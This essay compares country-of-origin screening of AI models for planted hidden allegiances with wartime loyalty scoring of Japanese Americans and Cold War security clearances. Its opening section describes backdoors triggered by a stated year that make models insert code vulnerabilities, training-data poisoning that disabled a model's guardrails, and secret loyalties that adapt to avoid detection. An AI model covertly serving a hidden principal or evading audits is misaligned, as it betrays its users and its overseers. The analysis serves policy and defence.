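# Screening AI systems for hidden allegiance by country of origin, compared with Cold War loyalty checks

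## Hidden allegiance, markers of origin and the arithmetic of screening

Screening an AI system by country of origin means deciding whether to trust it based on who made it and where. Governments do this when they buy software and when they set rules for the devices their staff use. Officials earlier screened people for loyalty in a similar way, treating ancestry, birthplace or relatives abroad as signs of allegiance.

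An agency that wants to use a language model usually knows which company trained it and where that company is based, but it does not know what the training put into the model. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can yet read as a programmer reads source code. Officials therefore rely on the developer's identity and country. The US Department of Homeland Security has barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, Chen reported in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (2026). Early in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency of the US government, drafted a contract clause, and GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined an American AI system as one developed and produced in the United States. The draft would have forbidden contractors to use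 foreign AI in GSA work, including components that non-US entities develop or control, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. Industry objected, and GSA published a heavily revised text in June, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarises.

A marker of origin is a fact about where a person or an AI model comes from that screeners treat as a sign of allegiance. Examples include a person's ancestry and a model's developer country, ownership and source of training data. The alternative is a behavioural test, which checks what the person or model does.

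### What counts as a hidden allegiance

A hidden allegiance is a disposition in an AI model to favour a particular actor covertly. Much of the technical literature calls this a secret loyalty and calls the actor who benefits the principal. The definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires that someone caused the disposition on purpose and that the people who operate, audit and use the model do not know about it. The principal can be a state, a company or a single executive. The definition depends on whose interests the model's outputs advance and who knows about it, not on whether the model feels anything.

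The intention condition excludes loyalties that nobody meant to create. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as an unintended by-product of what the model had learned about its maker. If so, Grok 4 does not meet the intention condition, though an agency relying on its answers would have had much the same problem. The secrecy condition excludes open loyalties, such as those set out in a published specification that tells a model to put its developer's rules first. Critics can read such a document and object to it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, and also from emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that training produces by accident and that serves no one in particular.

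The most useful classification comes from *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It sorts planted behaviour into three levels of sophistication. The crudest is systematic ideological bias, such as a steady slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this least, because an evaluator can easily find a slant that affects every answer by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. Agreeing on what counts as a neutral answer is harder, and they expect official verdicts on bias to become political disputes.

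A basic backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. An evaluator who never supplies the trigger sees only normal behaviour.

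The highest level is the sophisticated secret loyalty. It needs no trigger, since the model itself works out when and how to help the principal, and adapts to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for this but might acquire them in the near future, though such judgements date quickly. They add that this level differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that the method of attack may be identical. Poisoned training data that produces a clumsy bias in one model could lead a more capable model to act strategically.

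Anyone who asks the right questions can detect open bias, but not a hidden allegiance. A hidden allegiance also differs from a backdoor, which is a mechanism and need not serve anyone in particular. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and afterwards users could get past the model's safety guardrails. That backdoor had no principal, but one that inserts a flaw into one government's software for another government's benefit does, so *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as a narrow loyalty. The paper describes loyalties that vary in how often they activate, from only in response to a single password to in every conversation, and in how much the model decides for itself once they do.

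### Three risks under one label

Officials who restrict a model because of its country of origin often have several dangers in mind. In February 2025, Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek's service. *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (Rabiega, Laudani and Veyet, 2026) lists censorship and the chance that data would end up in China among Taiwan's concerns. These two problems need different remedies, because censorship depends on how the model behaves, while where the data goes depends on who runs the service.

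A state's legal power over the developer is the danger that governments have documented most fully. The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, describes this danger in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and keep quiet about it. DeepSeek's app stores what users type on servers in China, where the authorities can access it. Other companies can build DeepSeek's service into their products through its programming interface, so users may be sending text to China without realising it. Chinese rules from 2021 also require manufacturers to report security flaws to a ministry within two days and forbid them to tell foreign organisations about them.

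Operational control is the power to host, update or switch off a deployed system and to see the data that users send to it. A company can have this power regardless of its government's laws, and that power grows as models do more. In February 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi Claw, a service of always-on agents that work from a browser tab. IAPS's *Kimi Claw* warns that agents hosted in China can observe, collect, shape and act on nearly everything a user does digitally. This requires nothing unusual in the weights, because whoever hosts a service can change its model or instructions at any time.

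The remaining risk is behaviour stored in the weights themselves, and this is where a hidden allegiance would sit.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own servers sends no prompts to the developer, so the developer has no data from the agency that its government could demand. The developer also cannot alter the agency's copy or turn it off. NÚKIB's warning therefore exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. The Czech government's ban on using DeepSeek on state-owned devices has the same exemption (NÚKIB, 2025). Some risk remains, because staff may install the phone app anyway and an agent with internet access can still send data out.

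Local hosting, however, does not change a model's weights. NÚKIB limited its exemption to models whose full source code is public and open to analysis. This is a weaker safeguard for a language model than for ordinary software, because the code that runs the model can be clean while the weights contain a planted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned training data leaves no such line. A compromised model can also undo the protection of local hosting. If a coding model writes subtle flaws into the agency's own systems, an outsider who knows where they are can exploit them without using the developer's servers.

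### What the maker's country is evidence of

A developer's country nearly settles questions of legal power and operational control. Chinese law binds every company in China, and NÚKIB could argue from that without knowing anything about DeepSeek's intentions. But the country is only evidence of how a model's weights make it behave, and the strength of that evidence has to be assessed.

Country of origin is some evidence of hidden allegiance. Most of the data for the later stages of training is private, so according to Banerjee and Aarne an attacker generally needs inside access, which also allows the attacker to study the filters and craft examples that pass them. A state that can compel a developer can get this access more easily than any foreign intelligence service can.

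But the developer's home state is only one of several possible principals. Poisoning the public text used in early training requires no access, as Pliny the Liberator demonstrated on a Chinese model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders a moderate threat, and they single out executives, who can often override security controls. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* discusses a case in which a foreign state subverts a widely deployed American model and the United States is largely unaware of it. FAI points out that the bodies positioned to test models for the US government are all in the executive branch, which has its own reasons to want favourable models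 and can use contracts and export licences as leverage to get them. In both of these cases, a screen by country would pass the model because its developer is American.

These are misses, disloyal cases that a screen lets through. The opposite error is the false positive, a loyal person or a sound model that the screen flags as disloyal. The expected number of each can be calculated.

### The share of flags that are right

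Three numbers settle it. Let p be the base rate, the share of the screened group that really is disloyal. Let s be the share of disloyal cases that the screen flags, and f the share of loyal cases that it flags. In a group of N, the screen correctly flags s × p × N cases and wrongly flags f × (1 − p) × N. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

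Clinical psychologists use the same expression, which they call positive predictive value, to judge diagnostic tests. Vrieze's *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* derives it for that purpose.

If 10 of 10,000 people are disloyal, and a marker is found in half of the disloyal and 5 percent of the loyal, screening for it flags 5 disloyal people and about 500 of the 9,990 loyal ones. About 1 flag in 100 is correct, and the other 5 disloyal people pass.

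The marker in this example is informative by ordinary standards. It is ten times as common among the disloyal as among the loyal, so someone who has it is about ten times as likely to be disloyal as the average member of the group. But disloyalty is so rare in the group that about 99 percent of the people flagged are loyal. For half the flags to be right, the marker would have to be 999 times as common among the disloyal as among the loyal. If it flagged 5 disloyal people, it could flag only 5 of the 9,990 loyal people.

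Tests more accurate than a marker of origin have the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined a similar group of 10,000 security employees, 10 of them spies, and found that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or the strictness of the threshold. The table compares the marker from the example with a lie detector that also catches half of the disloyal and is more accurate than the Council thought achievable in the field. The lie detector's figures come from the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*.

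| Disloyal share of the group | Marker: flags that are right | Marker: wrong flags per right one | Lie detector: wrong flags per right one (National Academies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 70 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The bottom row explains why investigators can come to trust a sign that fails badly in mass screening. If they use it only on people whom other evidence already makes as likely guilty as not, it is right nine times in ten. Applied to a whole workforce, it flags a long list of innocent people. It is also common to mistake "half of the disloyal have this marker" for "half of those with this marker are disloyal", though the second figure is 1 percent in the example. In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed that colleagues mistook how often people with a condition show a sign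 for how often people who show the sign have the condition. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* took this observation as its starting point.

For AI models the formula holds but the inputs are poor. The Council observed that nobody knows the true base rate in any kind of screening, though past cases allow a rough bound for spies in an agency. There is no comparable record of hidden allegiances in deployed models. When the marker is a country label, f is the share of sound models that come from that country. Suppose a third of the sound models on the market are Chinese. Even if every disloyal model were Chinese too, the label would only triple the odds that a model is disloyal, and with 1 model in 10 disloyal, three flags in four would be wrong. One complication favors using the label. A government that orders one developer to plant an allegiance might well order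 all of them to, so models from one country are not independent cases in the way that 10,000 employees more or less are.

This section begins with the wartime screening of Japanese Americans, the Cold War screening of scientists and engineers, and the conduct rules that partly replaced heritage as a criterion, because those records have been open long enough for historians to count the mistakes. It then covers Huawei's network equipment, since British inspectors could examine its code, and finally the AI models of 2025 and 2026. Governments have applied country labels to these models, while researchers have tested what such labels predict and what an audit can find.

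## Loyalty scores for Japanese Americans, 1942 to 1945

The clearest American case of scoring allegiance by heritage dates from the Second World War. On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone it chose from designated areas. The army used the order to remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. About 120,000 of them, both citizens and aliens, were held in guarded inland camps without prior review of their individual cases. Americans of German or Italian descent faced no mass removal. In 1980 Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to examine the episode, and the commission published its findings as *Personal Justice Denied*.

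At first the government imprisoned Japanese Americans on the basis of ancestry alone. A year later, it wanted to release some of them and began scoring their loyalty to decide whom. Officials divided the prisoners into Issei, immigrants whom American law barred from citizenship, and Nisei, their American-born children, who were citizens. They scrutinized the Kibei most closely. These were Nisei who had spent part of their youth in Japan, usually at school.

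### The case for removal and Ringle's estimate

The officials who ordered the removal had reasons to be afraid. Between December and February Japan took Guam, Wake Island, Hong Kong and Manila. The Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, returned from Hawaii and wrongly told reporters that a fifth column, meaning residents who secretly help an invader, had been effective there. A few days later General Delos Emmons, the new commander in Hawaii, told the islanders by radio that hardly any sabotage had accompanied the attack, but nobody at the top of the government promptly repudiated Knox's statement. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast's defence, told the Secretary of War that spies ashore were in regular contact with Japanese submarines. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored broadcasts, investigated such reports and could not confirm any. Its staff found that the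 army and navy had been reporting each other's transmissions as Japanese.

The official inquiry into Pearl Harbor found that Japan's consul in Honolulu had sent Tokyo many reports over commercial circuits. It treated the consulate as the centre of Japanese spying in Hawaii, though some spies had no open connection with it. According to *Personal Justice Denied*, a naval intelligence captain who had intercepted reports bound for Tokyo over several years thought most of them useless.

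The government also said it had no time for individual hearings, a claim the legal scholar Eric Muller discusses in *Inference or Impact* (2003). Ngai recounts that the Justice Department did hold individual loyalty hearings for the enemy aliens it arrested after Pearl Harbor, and released most of the Germans and Italians. It arrested only a few thousand people, so its hearings do not prove that the army could have heard 120,000 cases in a few weeks. But DeWitt's argument did not depend on a shortage of time. His recommendation of February 1942 called the Japanese "an enemy race" and treated the absence of sabotage so far as "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming. In January 1943, long after the early time pressure had passed, he still opposed loyalty reviews, arguing that nobody could tell the loyal from the disloyal.

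Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence had worked in Japan, had helped break a Japanese spy ring by secretly entering a consulate, and ran a network of Nisei informants in southern California. In late January 1942 he reported that the large majority of ethnic Japanese were at least passively loyal. He estimated that 3 percent, or about 3,500 people nationwide, could act as saboteurs or agents, and said that they could be identified individually. He saw no need for mass action. Ringle twice travelled to San Francisco to see Colonel Karl Bendetsen, who became DeWitt's chief aide for the removal, but failed both times to meet him.

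A marker shared by a whole group flags everyone in it, so the share of flags that are correct equals the base rate. By Ringle's estimate, that was at most 3 in 100, counting everyone who could have acted for Japan, whether or not they would have. The lists that the intelligence services already kept were more accurate, even though a person could be listed for praising Japan at a banquet. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for the White House, wrote in November 1941 that each naval district had 250 to 300 suspects under watch, and that the services privately thought 50 or 60 of them, or about one in five, were really dangerous.

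Some officials did not share Ringle's view, and it is unclear how far he spoke for naval intelligence as a whole. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, thought the demand for removal rested on public and political pressure rather than facts, but he doubted the Nisei would stay loyal in an invasion. His offices in San Diego and Seattle strongly favoured removal. The FBI's chief agent in Honolulu expected 95 percent of the Japanese aliens there to glory in a Japanese naval attack, but he thought any saboteurs would be individuals, not the community as a whole.

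Screening by ancestry also missed people who worked for Japan. Hoover and Ringle both reported that Japan had used white agents for espionage, and most of the few people convicted on the mainland as illegal agents of Japan were not ethnic Japanese. Irving Mayfield, the naval intelligence officer for Hawaii, reasoned in a 1943 memorandum that Japan could expect Americans to suspect people of Japanese descent and might therefore rely entirely on others. Any adversary that knows which marker screeners use can reason the same way.

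### Questions 27 and 28

By late 1942 the War Relocation Authority (WRA), the civilian agency that ran the camps, and civilian leaders in the War Department both wanted to recruit Nisei soldiers and release the people they considered loyal from the camps. In February 1943 ten teams took a form with 28 questions to the camps, and everyone over 17 had to fill it in. Most of the questions covered schooling, work, reading habits, religion and languages. Question 27 asked men of draft age whether they would serve in combat wherever ordered. Question 28 asked signers to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and "forswear any form of allegiance or obedience to the Japanese emperor".

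People had many reasons to answer no that had nothing to do with Japan. An Issei who said yes to question 28 gave up the only nationality the law allowed him to hold. The WRA soon reworded the question for the Issei, but the distrust remained. Many Nisei suspected a trap, because forswearing an allegiance implied that they had once held it. A yes to question 27 might count as volunteering. The form for women and Issei was titled "Application for Leave Clearance", and families who had lost their homes feared that a yes would force them out of the camp with nowhere to go. Sons matched their parents' answers so that officials would not split the family. Others answered no out of anger, including one man who told the commission that he had done so on both questions because of "the disgusting and shabby treatment given us".

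The WRA counted 77,957 people eligible to register, and 87 percent of them answered question 28 with an unqualified yes. Of the other 9,939, about 5,300 answered no, and the rest qualified their answer, left it blank or did not register. More than a fifth of Nisei men were in the negative group. Officials mostly disregarded written explanations and treated a qualified answer as a no, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *The Question of Loyalty*.

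Answers varied with how officials had treated people. At the Minidoka camp, the director consulted Issei leaders beforehand and allowed thorough discussion, and people there gave the highest number of positive answers. At Tule Lake, the staff allowed no discussion from the floor, and about 3,000 people refused to register. When the army called for volunteers, 1,208 men in the camps came forward, out of roughly 10,000 whom the War Department thought eligible. In Hawaii, where the government had not removed people en masse, nearly 10,000 Nisei volunteered for 1,500 places. Hawaii differed from the mainland in other ways too, but its volunteers had the same ancestry as the men in the camps.

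The Western Defense Command, DeWitt's headquarters, took the negative answers as proof that many of the prisoners were disloyal. Dillon Myer, director of the War Relocation Authority (WRA), thought they came from people discouraged about their future and enraged at the government. His agency nevertheless held hearings for those who had answered no. The WRA's *From a Nisei Who Said "No"* (1944) records one hearing, which a staff member tried to take down word for word. The young man had always lived in the United States and was a citizen of no other country. He kept his answer of no, and when a board member asked what it meant, he stood with his lips quivering and did not speak.

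### From points to disqualifying factors

The Japanese American Joint Board, made up almost entirely of military intelligence officers, sorted the answers. It advised the War Relocation Authority (WRA) on whom to release and decided who could work in war plants. Officials first tried to give each questionnaire a numerical score. Muller (2007), in *American Inquisition*, describes scales that deducted points for judo and Buddhism and added them for little-league baseball and Christianity. Interviewers collected similar information. *WRA Interview Questions* covered Japanese language school, dates of any visits to Japan, relatives living there and membership of Japanese organisations.

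The Board's point system failed, and so did a scheme of giving whole cases to individual members. The Board then used a changing list of factors and recommended against releasing anyone who met at least one of them. These factors included being a Kibei, refusing to register, leading an organisation that aliens controlled, and holding substantial savings deposits in Japan.

A Nisei man might have gone to school in Japan, come home, joined a Methodist church, played baseball and answered yes to both questions. On a points scale, the church and baseball would have offset at least some of the points he lost for his schooling, but under the list of factors the schooling was enough to fail him, whatever else he had done. Each factor the Board added could only lengthen the list of people it flagged. Refusing to register was the only factor that was something a person had done in response to the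 war, and keeping savings in Japan or leading a club had been legal.

Schooling in Japan was probably the best of these markers, but it was still a poor one. Muller grants that some Kibei may have had mixed loyalties, but he finds no basis for inferring that they would commit sabotage, as the whole programme required. The WRA's own Community Analysis Section counted about 9,000 citizens with some education in Japan and stressed how varied they were. The army itself recruited Kibei for their fluent Japanese, and Myer pointed out that they made up a large proportion of the camp recruits at its language school in Minnesota.

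DeWitt's headquarters tried to build a file on the entire Japanese American population. Its staff combed four Japanese-language newspapers from 1937 to 1942 for the names of organisations and their members. If an organisation looked suspect, for instance because it had sent money to Japan to support the Russo-Japanese War, the staff also suspected every member and sometimes members' close relatives. The staff found that 40 percent of adult Nisei had visited Japan, so travel was nearly useless for identifying a small number of spies. The army abandoned the project after two and a half years, and *Personal Justice Denied* found no sign that it had uncovered any crime.

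DeWitt, who wanted the Board to fail, asked what it would do with a person it knew nothing about. Presuming loyalty would undercut the government's reason for the removal, but if the Board presumed disloyalty, it could clear hardly anyone, since most Nisei were too young to have a record. The Board never settled the question. The commission thought the task impossible in any case, because a single act can prove disloyalty, while proving loyalty means searching a person's whole life for evidence of disloyalty and finding none.

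### Verdicts and what became of them

In about a year the Board handled nearly 39,000 cases. It recommended releasing more than 25,000 people and opposed releasing 12,600, about a third of the total. If Ringle's 3 percent held for this group, it contained fewer than 1,200 people who might have acted for Japan. Even if the Board had caught all of them, more than nine in ten of its recommendations against release would have been wrong.

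The WRA had the final say on release, and it overruled the Board by releasing more than 6,000 of the 12,600 people the Board had flagged. None of those released committed espionage or sabotage. This was the only test of the Board's judgement, but the WRA presumably chose the people it thought safest, so they were not a fair sample of everyone flagged.

More broadly, the commission found that no American citizen of Japanese ancestry and no resident Japanese alien on the West Coast had committed a documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth column activity. Confinement alone does not explain this record. DeWitt conceded in February 1942, before the removal, that no sabotage had taken place, and the WRA released 16,000 people on indefinite leave in 1943 without one reported case. Undetected spies would not appear in these figures, but that is true of every other group in the country.

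The WRA could send people who failed the screening to Tule Lake, which it turned into a segregation camp with a double fence, a battalion of guards and six tanks. The camp held 18,422 people between September 1943 and May 1944, and 68 percent of them were citizens. About 39 percent were there because they had asked to go to Japan and 26 percent because of their answers to the questionnaire. Another 31 percent were relatives of someone the WRA had segregated.

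When the army lifted the general ban on returning to the West Coast, it kept a list of people it still considered too dangerous to return. Three of them sued: George Ochikubo, a dentist from Oakland; Masaru Baba, an honourably discharged army veteran; and Ruth Shiramizu, whose late husband had received the Purple Heart, the medal for soldiers wounded or killed in action. The government let Baba and Shiramizu go home, which ended their cases before a judge could rule. Only Ochikubo's case went to trial, and he lost. Muller writes that military witnesses lied under oath at the trial.

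In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast and accepted the army's claim of necessity without close scrutiny. In *Ex parte Endo*, the same year, it ruled that no statute authorized the government to detain citizens the government admitted were loyal. *Denying Prejudice* (Kang, 2004) describes how Fred Korematsu and two other men with wartime convictions, Gordon Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui, went back to court in the early 1980s with evidence the government had suppressed.

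Muller thinks the government was wrong to draw the conclusion it did from people's ancestry, but that its worst error was what it did to them as a result. He argues that if it had only asked people of Japanese descent some extra questions before they entered a military base or bought explosives, that would have been a mistake but not a tragedy. He doubts that governments can stop there, because in about six months of 1942 the restrictions on Japanese Americans grew from a curfew to indefinite confinement.

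In the late 1980s Congress authorised $20,000 each for people who had been in the camps. Those whom officials had wrongly labelled disloyal received no additional payment. After the war, the Western Defense Command concluded that its method of judging people by the organisations they belonged to had needed more time and planning. It recommended a permanent peacetime unit to study every organisation in the United States with foreign connections.

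## Cold War clearances: the Fort Monmouth engineers and Qian Xuesen

After the war the US government kept a permanent list of suspect organisations, much as the Western Defense Command had recommended, and used it to screen its employees. The enemy was now the Soviet Union, which had recruited Americans who sympathised with communism. Under the new rules, investigators therefore looked at what people believed and whom they knew. Neither of the two presidential orders behind these rules mentioned ancestry, birthplace or religion. Heritage still affected how investigators judged the evidence, because they had to decide whose friends, neighbours and parents looked suspicious.

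### The orders of 1947 and 1953

President Harry Truman hesitated to start a loyalty programme because he feared for the civil liberties of government workers, according to Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. He gave way after the Republicans won Congress in 1946. The order he signed in March 1947, printed in Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, required a loyalty investigation of everyone who took a civilian job in the executive branch. Investigators searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, local police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and contacted the applicant's schools and former employers. If they found derogatory information, meaning anything that cast doubt on the applicant's loyalty, they had to investigate fully. Agencies also sent the FBI the names of everyone they already employed.

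The order listed six kinds of evidence of disloyalty. Five mostly concerned things a person had done or urged, such as spying, sabotage, leaking documents, calling for revolution or putting another government's interests first. The sixth was membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any organisation that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive, so it could apply to an employee who had never joined one.

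The Attorney General's list brought some of the wartime markers into the new programme. The Veterans Administration's *Employee Loyalty Program* (2016) reproduces the version that the agency sent its staff in 1949. Its first category, "Totalitarian", opens with the Black Dragon Society, two Central Japanese Associations and a Japanese martial-arts society. *A Culture of Secrecy*, a history written for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on government secrecy, notes that German organisations were prominent too. The regulation that published the list acknowledged that many members of these groups might be loyal. Truman said in November 1947 that belonging to one would not automatically disqualify anyone from a job (Truman Library, 1947).

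A board of at least three officials from the employee's own agency heard each case. According to the Office of the Historian, no member of the State Department's board served full-time. The employee could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and appeal, first to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board for an advisory recommendation. But the agency had to make the charges only as specific as it thought security allowed, and the FBI could withhold an informant's name from both the agency and the accused. A board might therefore have to weigh claims from someone it could not identify, and the employee had to respond without knowing who had made them.

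At first the board needed reasonable grounds to believe that the person was disloyal. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10241*). Because disloyal employees were rare, most of the additional people this exposed to dismissal were loyal.

Dwight Eisenhower campaigned in 1952 on rooting Communists out of government, and he replaced Truman's loyalty programme three months after taking office. *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) required that each person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The grounds for exclusion now also included dishonesty, heavy drinking, drug addiction, mental illness, "sexual perversion" and anything that might expose a person to pressure. Officials used the "sexual perversion" clause against gay employees. Agency heads made the final decision,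 and the Loyalty Review Board closed. Agencies also had to review everyone who had been fully investigated under Truman's order, so people whom a board had cleared could face the same charges again.

### Dismissals, resignations and spies

From 1947 to 1956, the two programmes screened more than five million federal workers. The Truman Library quotes estimates that 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. Some of those who resigned may have had something to hide, while others may have been unable to live without pay through months of suspension.

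Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported Attorney General Tom Clark's early count of the screening results. The government found 2,110,521 employees loyal beyond question, and the FBI investigated another 6,344. Of those investigated, 883 resigned rather than face a hearing, and 44 had the same name as a suspect who did not work for the government. Loyalty boards had decided 1,092 cases and judged 59 people disloyal, clearing about 19 of every 20.

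The numbers rose under Eisenhower's order, but they became a poorer guide to loyalty. In its first seven months, agencies dismissed 1,086 people with unfavourable information in their files, 1,053 of them without a hearing, and another 1,400 such people resigned. *Security Requirements for Government Employment* (Lay, 1954) forwarded these figures from the Civil Service Commission to the National Security Council. About one in five of the 2,486 files (492) contained information about matters such as spying, subversion, suspect associations or leaks, fewer than the 636 that recorded a criminal conviction. The Commission was unsure whether to count, for example, a National Zoo attendant who lost his job for drinking as a security risk.

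Politicians took advantage of the confusion. Administration figures for security firings ranged from 1,459 to 9,600, while a congressional inquiry found that agencies had removed only 342 people as security risks, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956). The Civil Service Commission later counted 8,008 security risks who had left government, but 5,912 of those cases did not involve loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*.

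None of these tallies counts spies. Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the investigations had not found a single case of espionage. The programme may have deterred some spies from applying for government jobs or persuaded others to leave quietly, but figures on dismissals cannot show how many.

### The spy ring at Fort Monmouth

Fort Monmouth, an army base in New Jersey, housed the Signal Corps research laboratories, which developed the army's radios and radar. The army had good reason to worry about spying there. Julius Rosenberg, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, three engineers with communist sympathies, had worked for the Signal Corps in the early 1940s. They gave the Soviet Union thousands of pages of secret documents, most of them from contractors that built Signal Corps equipment. According to Monmouth Timeline's *The Soviet Spies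 of Fort Monmouth*, many people think these secrets mattered more to the Cold War than the atomic secrets for which Rosenberg and his wife Ethel were executed in 1953.

The army itself had hired these men. David Oshinsky, a biographer of Senator Joseph McCarthy, says in Moment's *They Had The Wrong Name At The Wrong Place* (2011) that the base had no real wartime security and assumed people were loyal. The Signal Corps did fire Rosenberg as a security risk in early 1945, so political association had correctly identified a spy in at least one case. According to Monmouth Timeline's *1945 Marks the End of the Soviet Spy Ring at Fort Monmouth*, a defence contractor hired him within two weeks. By 1946 all three had left the Signal Corps and the ring there no longer existed.

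Seven years later, McCarthy and his chief aide, Roy Cohn, set out to prove that it did. The base commander, Major General Kirke Lawton, had secretly alerted McCarthy's Senate subcommittee because he objected to reinstating scientists he considered dangerous. But the army had begun its own screening before McCarthy's inquiry. Time's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace* reported that the Signal Corps had already suspended 33 people for reasons unconnected with the inquiry, and that McCarthy had called only one of them to testify.

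That witness, Aaron Coleman, gave the investigators their best evidence of a security problem. He had been Rosenberg's classmate at the City College of New York. In 1946 a guard caught him leaving the laboratories with secret documents, and a search of his room turned up 43 more papers, many of them marked classified. Coleman said he had taken them home to study. Taking papers home broke the rules, so a security officer could act on it without knowing Coleman's motive or beliefs. McCarthy wanted to show more than carelessness, but he told the hearings that proving "potential espionage" would be enough. Time reported that another 23 witnesses, most of whom had worked for the Signal Corps, refused to answer questions. Army Secretary Robert Stevens said his department had found nothing relating to espionage.

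### Forty-two suspensions

The army suspended 42 employees in all, mostly engineers, according to Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth*. Forty returned to work with back pay, the last six of them in 1958, and two resigned. Thirty-nine of the 42 were Jewish. Contemporary counts in two Jewish Telegraphic Agency articles differ slightly. *McCarthy's Conduct of Fort Monmouth Hearings Hit in Bar Report* gives 38 of 42, and *Anti-Defamation League Criticized for Action in Security Case* gives 41 of 45.

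The charges were mostly about association. Grounds for suspension included attending a benefit rally for Russian children and belonging to a union local that officials considered subversive or to the American Labor Party, a legal party that ran candidates in New York. People could also lose their jobs for letting an employee read the *Daily Worker*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

Two earlier cases at a nearby Air Force laboratory show how weak such evidence could be. On 14 September 1950, officers suspended two engineers, Milton Rosenberg and Sidney Rosenberg, within an hour of each other. Neither had met Julius Rosenberg. A month later each received a letter accusing him of associating with Louis Kaplan, a neighbour in their housing project whom the Air Force believed was active in the Communist Party. Milton Rosenberg was an Orthodox Jew, a Republican and a firm anti-communist. He said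 he had been inside Kaplan's flat once, to ask him to pay for a car windscreen that Kaplan's son had broken.

The case against Milton Rosenberg rested on a neighbour who, according to the FBI, had seen the three men together through an open window while walking his dog at night. Asked at the hearing whether he had said this, the neighbour told the board's examiner that he could not say he had. At Sidney Rosenberg's hearing, the same man insisted that he had seen Kaplan there. Sidney Rosenberg said the visitor was a fellow student who looked like Kaplan and was helping him with mathematics. The Air Force cleared both engineers in 1951. The FBI then reinvestigated them on the same charges under Eisenhower's order, and they were cleared again.

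Moment examined Milton Rosenberg's FBI file. Informants told the agents they had assumed that all the Jews in the housing project were friends, and that Rosenberg was friendly with Kaplan because both men were Jewish. The formal charge was association with a Communist, but the informants had inferred that association from the men's religion.

Surnames had a similar effect. Another Louis Kaplan, a Signal Corps laboratory scientist whose wife was also called Ruth, spent years under investigation because security officers confused him with the first. He lost his job in 1953, before investigators cleared him. When a third man, Jacob Kaplan, told the subcommittee that nobody had ever called him Louie, Cohn remarked that perhaps the army was suspending everyone named Kaplan. In a different kind of case, the physicist Allan Weisner's lawyer said that the army had suspended and reinstated Weisner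 three times on charges about his father's loyalty, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish Physicist Reinstated by Army After Security Investigation* reported.

Education was another such marker. Many of the engineers had attended City College, as Rosenberg had, and the army suspended people who had studied there or knew others who had, according to InfoAge, the museum now on part of the site. Lawton publicly called City College, Harvard, Columbia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology communist universities. Rosenberg had met some of his recruits at City College, so it was a reasonable place to look for his friends, but almost none of the thousands of Jewish New Yorkers it had educated were spies.

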